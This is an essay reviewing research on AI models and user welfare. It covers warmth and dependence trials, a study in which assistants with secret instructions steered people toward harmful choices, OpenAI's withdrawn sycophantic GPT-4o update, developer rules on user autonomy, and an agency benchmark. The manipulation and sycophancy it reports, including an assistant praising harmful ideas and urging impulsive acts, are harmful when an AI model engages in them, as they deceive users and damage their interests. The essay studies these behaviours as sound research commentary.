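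Over the month, about 23 per cent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one more person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a warm version instead of a cold one. They compare this pattern to the early stages of dependence. The comparison is reasonable as a warning, but it rests on modest trends in people's own ratings over one month, and the pattern falls far short of addiction.

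*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports another four-week trial, run by researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. People who used the chatbot for longer each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and to socialise less with other people. But participants chose how long to use it, so heavy use may have made people lonely, or lonely people may have used it more.

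*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found more encouraging results. People who talked to a companion chatbot every day for a week felt less lonely after each session, and they had underestimated how much it would help. The control group also became less lonely over the week, so the chatbot doesn't explain all of the improvement, but on most days chatbot users were less lonely after their sessions than the control group. Relief straight after a conversation is a real benefit, but Kirk's participants had a similar lift in mood, with no detectable effect on their health at the end of the month.

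### Assistants with hidden aims

Users may also approve of an assistant that is working against them. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary decisions about what to buy or how to handle an emotional problem, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an assistant. One assistant tried to help. Another had secret instructions to push a harmful option, and a third had the same instructions plus a list of psychological tactics.

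In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in about 42 per cent of cases after talking to either manipulative assistant, compared with 13 per cent after talking to the neutral one. In the purchasing scenarios, the rate was about 60 per cent for both manipulative assistants. The paper gives two different figures for the neutral one, 28 and 36 per cent. The list of tactics made little difference, which suggests that a company could steer its users just by giving an assistant a hidden aim.

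Most people still thought the assistant had helped them:

| Assistant | Called it helpful (purchases) | Called it helpful (emotional problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.5% | 87.1% |
| Hidden aim | 86.8% | 86.4% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 78.9% | 75.6% |

The neutral assistant got the most approval and also led people to better choices than the other assistants did. But for emotional problems, its approval rating was less than 1 percentage point higher than that of the assistant with a plain hidden aim, which led people to harmful options about three times as often. A developer who looked only at approval could easily miss this difference in harm.

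Sabour and colleagues judged which options were harmful by their own standard, not the participants'. This hardly matters in some cases, since one of the products didn't exist and nobody wants to pay for a nonexistent product. Their judgment is more debatable in the emotional scenarios, where they counted venting to a friend as a harmful way to cope. Participants also had nothing to lose, and might have been more careful with their own money.

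### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT. Users had approved of the new version in tests, but OpenAI had to withdraw it after release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also gave the model more recent data and changed how the model used its memory of past conversations. Each change looked good by itself, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

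Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If users' ratings make up a fifth of the total, the frank answer wins:

frank: (0.8 × 8) + (0.2 × 5) = 7.4

flattering: (0.8 × 6) + (0.2 × 9) = 6.6

If they make up two-fifths, the flattering answer wins:

frank: (0.6 × 8) + (0.4 × 5) = 6.8

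flattering: (0.6 × 6) + (0.4 × 9) = 7.2

Neither answer has changed, and neither has anyone's opinion of them.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's required pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

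The update reached users on 24 and 25 April. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT began to praise almost any idea, however impractical or harmful. According to OpenAI, the chatbot also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On the night of Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, first for free users and then for paying ones, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

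OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update and said in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted by a user on the company's forum under the title *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). It later promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when users' ratings are good, but it did not promise to stop using ratings in training.

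Many users complained about the new version, so this was not quite a case of a company overruling its users for their own good. The people who liked it in tests had seen only a little of it, and the complaints came once far more people had used it for everyday conversations. Those complaints express preferences too, and probably better-informed ones. The episode is therefore good evidence against relying on early ratings, but weaker evidence against relying on what users want. It also doesn't show how much harm the flattery did, since OpenAI's account includes no measurement of users' welfare.

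### What developers tell their assistants

OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy in April 2025, in its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. Anthropic uses a similar document in training Claude, and it also warns that Claude's behaviour may fall short. These rules are therefore much stronger evidence of what developers are aiming for than of what users get.

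Suppose an experienced climber asks an assistant to help him plan his first climb without a rope. This is legal where he lives, and he has picked a remote cliff where he would endanger nobody else. He knows that a fall would probably kill him.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to help people on their own terms and also to care about their long-term wellbeing. When someone wants help with a legal activity that is dangerous only to themselves, it tells Claude to weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally to favour autonomy. If a climber wants help with a dangerous climb, Claude should therefore be frank about the danger and then help plan it.

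In the 2025 versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to interpret users' goals in light of their long-term flourishing. If a plan seems to conflict with a person's broader goals, the model should mention this briefly and leave the decision to them. OpenAI added that this does not allow a model to impose its own idea of what is best. ChatGPT might point out that the climber has talked about climbing into his sixties, but it should help him if he still wants to go.

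The two companies reach nearly the same answer. Both want the assistant to raise concerns about a person's welfare but let that person make the final decision about a risk that is their own. This is close to the standard for lawyers and doctors, and much milder than the approach of the coach in Anderson and colleagues' wellbeing mode.

Anthropic and OpenAI differ more in how they describe unhealthy dependence. Anthropic asks whether a person would endorse her reliance on Claude if she thought about it. Someone who has Claude write her code may not want to learn programming, in which case relying on it is fine. But a user who thinks Claude has uncovered a conspiracy against him would presumably also pass this test of endorsement on reflection. OpenAI instead named patterns its models should steer people away from, such as isolation, addiction and compulsive gambling. A list like this protects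 people who would endorse their own dependence, but the model still has to recognise the pattern. If the climber returns every week with a more dangerous plan, the model must decide whether he has a passion or an addiction, and neither company's general principles can settle that.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, puts human control above an AI's capability, autonomy and task completion. A model has to accept being shut down, and has to fail at a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. This kind of control lets people stop the model, but it doesn't determine whether the model should help the climber, because an assistant that lectures him and refuses can be as easy to shut down as one that helps.

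### Following instructions and supporting agency

In *HUMANAGENCYBENCH*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested how 20 models treat users' choices. They measured six kinds of behaviour that they think support human agency, a person's capacity to shape her future through her own actions. For each kind, a language model wrote 500 requests from imaginary users. Another model marked each answer out of 10, deducting points for each fault.

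| Behaviour | What the user does | What earns a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out something crucial | Asking for it | 12.8% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Makes a choice based on an unusual value | Accepting the value | 41.6% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes a false claim | Pointing it out | 30.7% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the AI to make a major life decision | Leaving the decision to the user | 38.7% |
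| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | Guiding without giving the answer | 30.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | Declining and explaining the AI's limits | 37.2% |

In one test, a statistics student asked for help understanding a result, but didn't want a direct explanation. One version of Claude suggested an experiment she could run and scored 10, while an older version explained the result and scored 0.

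In the student's case, following her instructions also supported her agency. The two conflict when a user asks the AI to decide whether she should leave her job, says she is too stressed to choose, and promises to do whatever it recommends. An assistant that does what she asks loses points. The models typically hesitated but then recommended something. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that training models to follow instructions can conflict with supporting agency.

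The scores also suggest that developers have resolved this conflict differently. Anthropic's models had the highest average for leaving important decisions to the user (60.7 per cent) but the lowest for accepting unusual values (23.3 per cent). A test of unusual values might involve someone who prefers a salary of 45,054 to one of 60,000 because it reads the same backwards. Meta's models scored highest on these tests (56.2 per cent) but only 30.3 per cent for leaving decisions to the user. xAI's models showed the same pattern. A model that went along with users would do well on unusual values and badly on important decisions.

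An average of all six scores therefore mixes deference with something close to paternalism. It rewards a model for respecting a strange preference about salaries, and also for refusing a stressed person's wish to let somebody else decide. Both responses can be right, but a user who asks the AI to choose may know herself well, and an assistant that insists she must decide is following its developer's view of how people ought to live. The benchmark treats the value a person places on deciding for herself as positive for everyone, although it could be negative in the earlier calculation about when an assistant should ask before acting.

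Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about what supports agency, and they measured this disagreement by having 468 people mark 900 of the answers. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, each person's marks agreed with the average of the others' at only 0.32. The AI marker agreed with the average human at 0.58. The benchmark is thus a fairly good summary of what a varied group of people thinks, though its members often disagree. Developers have since replaced the models in the test, so the scores are more useful for understanding the conflict than for choosing an assistant.

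### What nobody has measured

None of these studies shows how assistants affect people's welfare in the long run. The longest trials lasted about a month. Kirk's questionnaires on depression, loneliness and wellbeing come closest to measuring welfare, but they suit a hedonist view of it better than an objective-list view, because they can't show whether people learned more, kept their friends or became better at making decisions. Anthropic's researchers could see only single conversations, so they would probably not find out if a woman regretted a break-up message a year later.

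The studies also provide little evidence about informed preferences. Kirk and colleagues could have told new participants that the warm assistant would lose most of its extra appeal within a month and make no difference to their health, and then asked which version they wanted. Some would probably still have picked the warm one. An assistant designed to follow informed preferences should then be warm with them, but one designed to promote welfare would need another reason to be warm.

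Most of the trials compare one AI with another, so they can't show whether people would be better off without any. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a better comparison, between people who talk to the companion chatbot Replika and people who play games instead. A trial like this could run for a year or more, but the assistant might change in that time. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. Researchers could address this by randomly assigning people to assistants with a particular trait, such as warmth or willingness to disagree, and keeping that trait constant as the models change.
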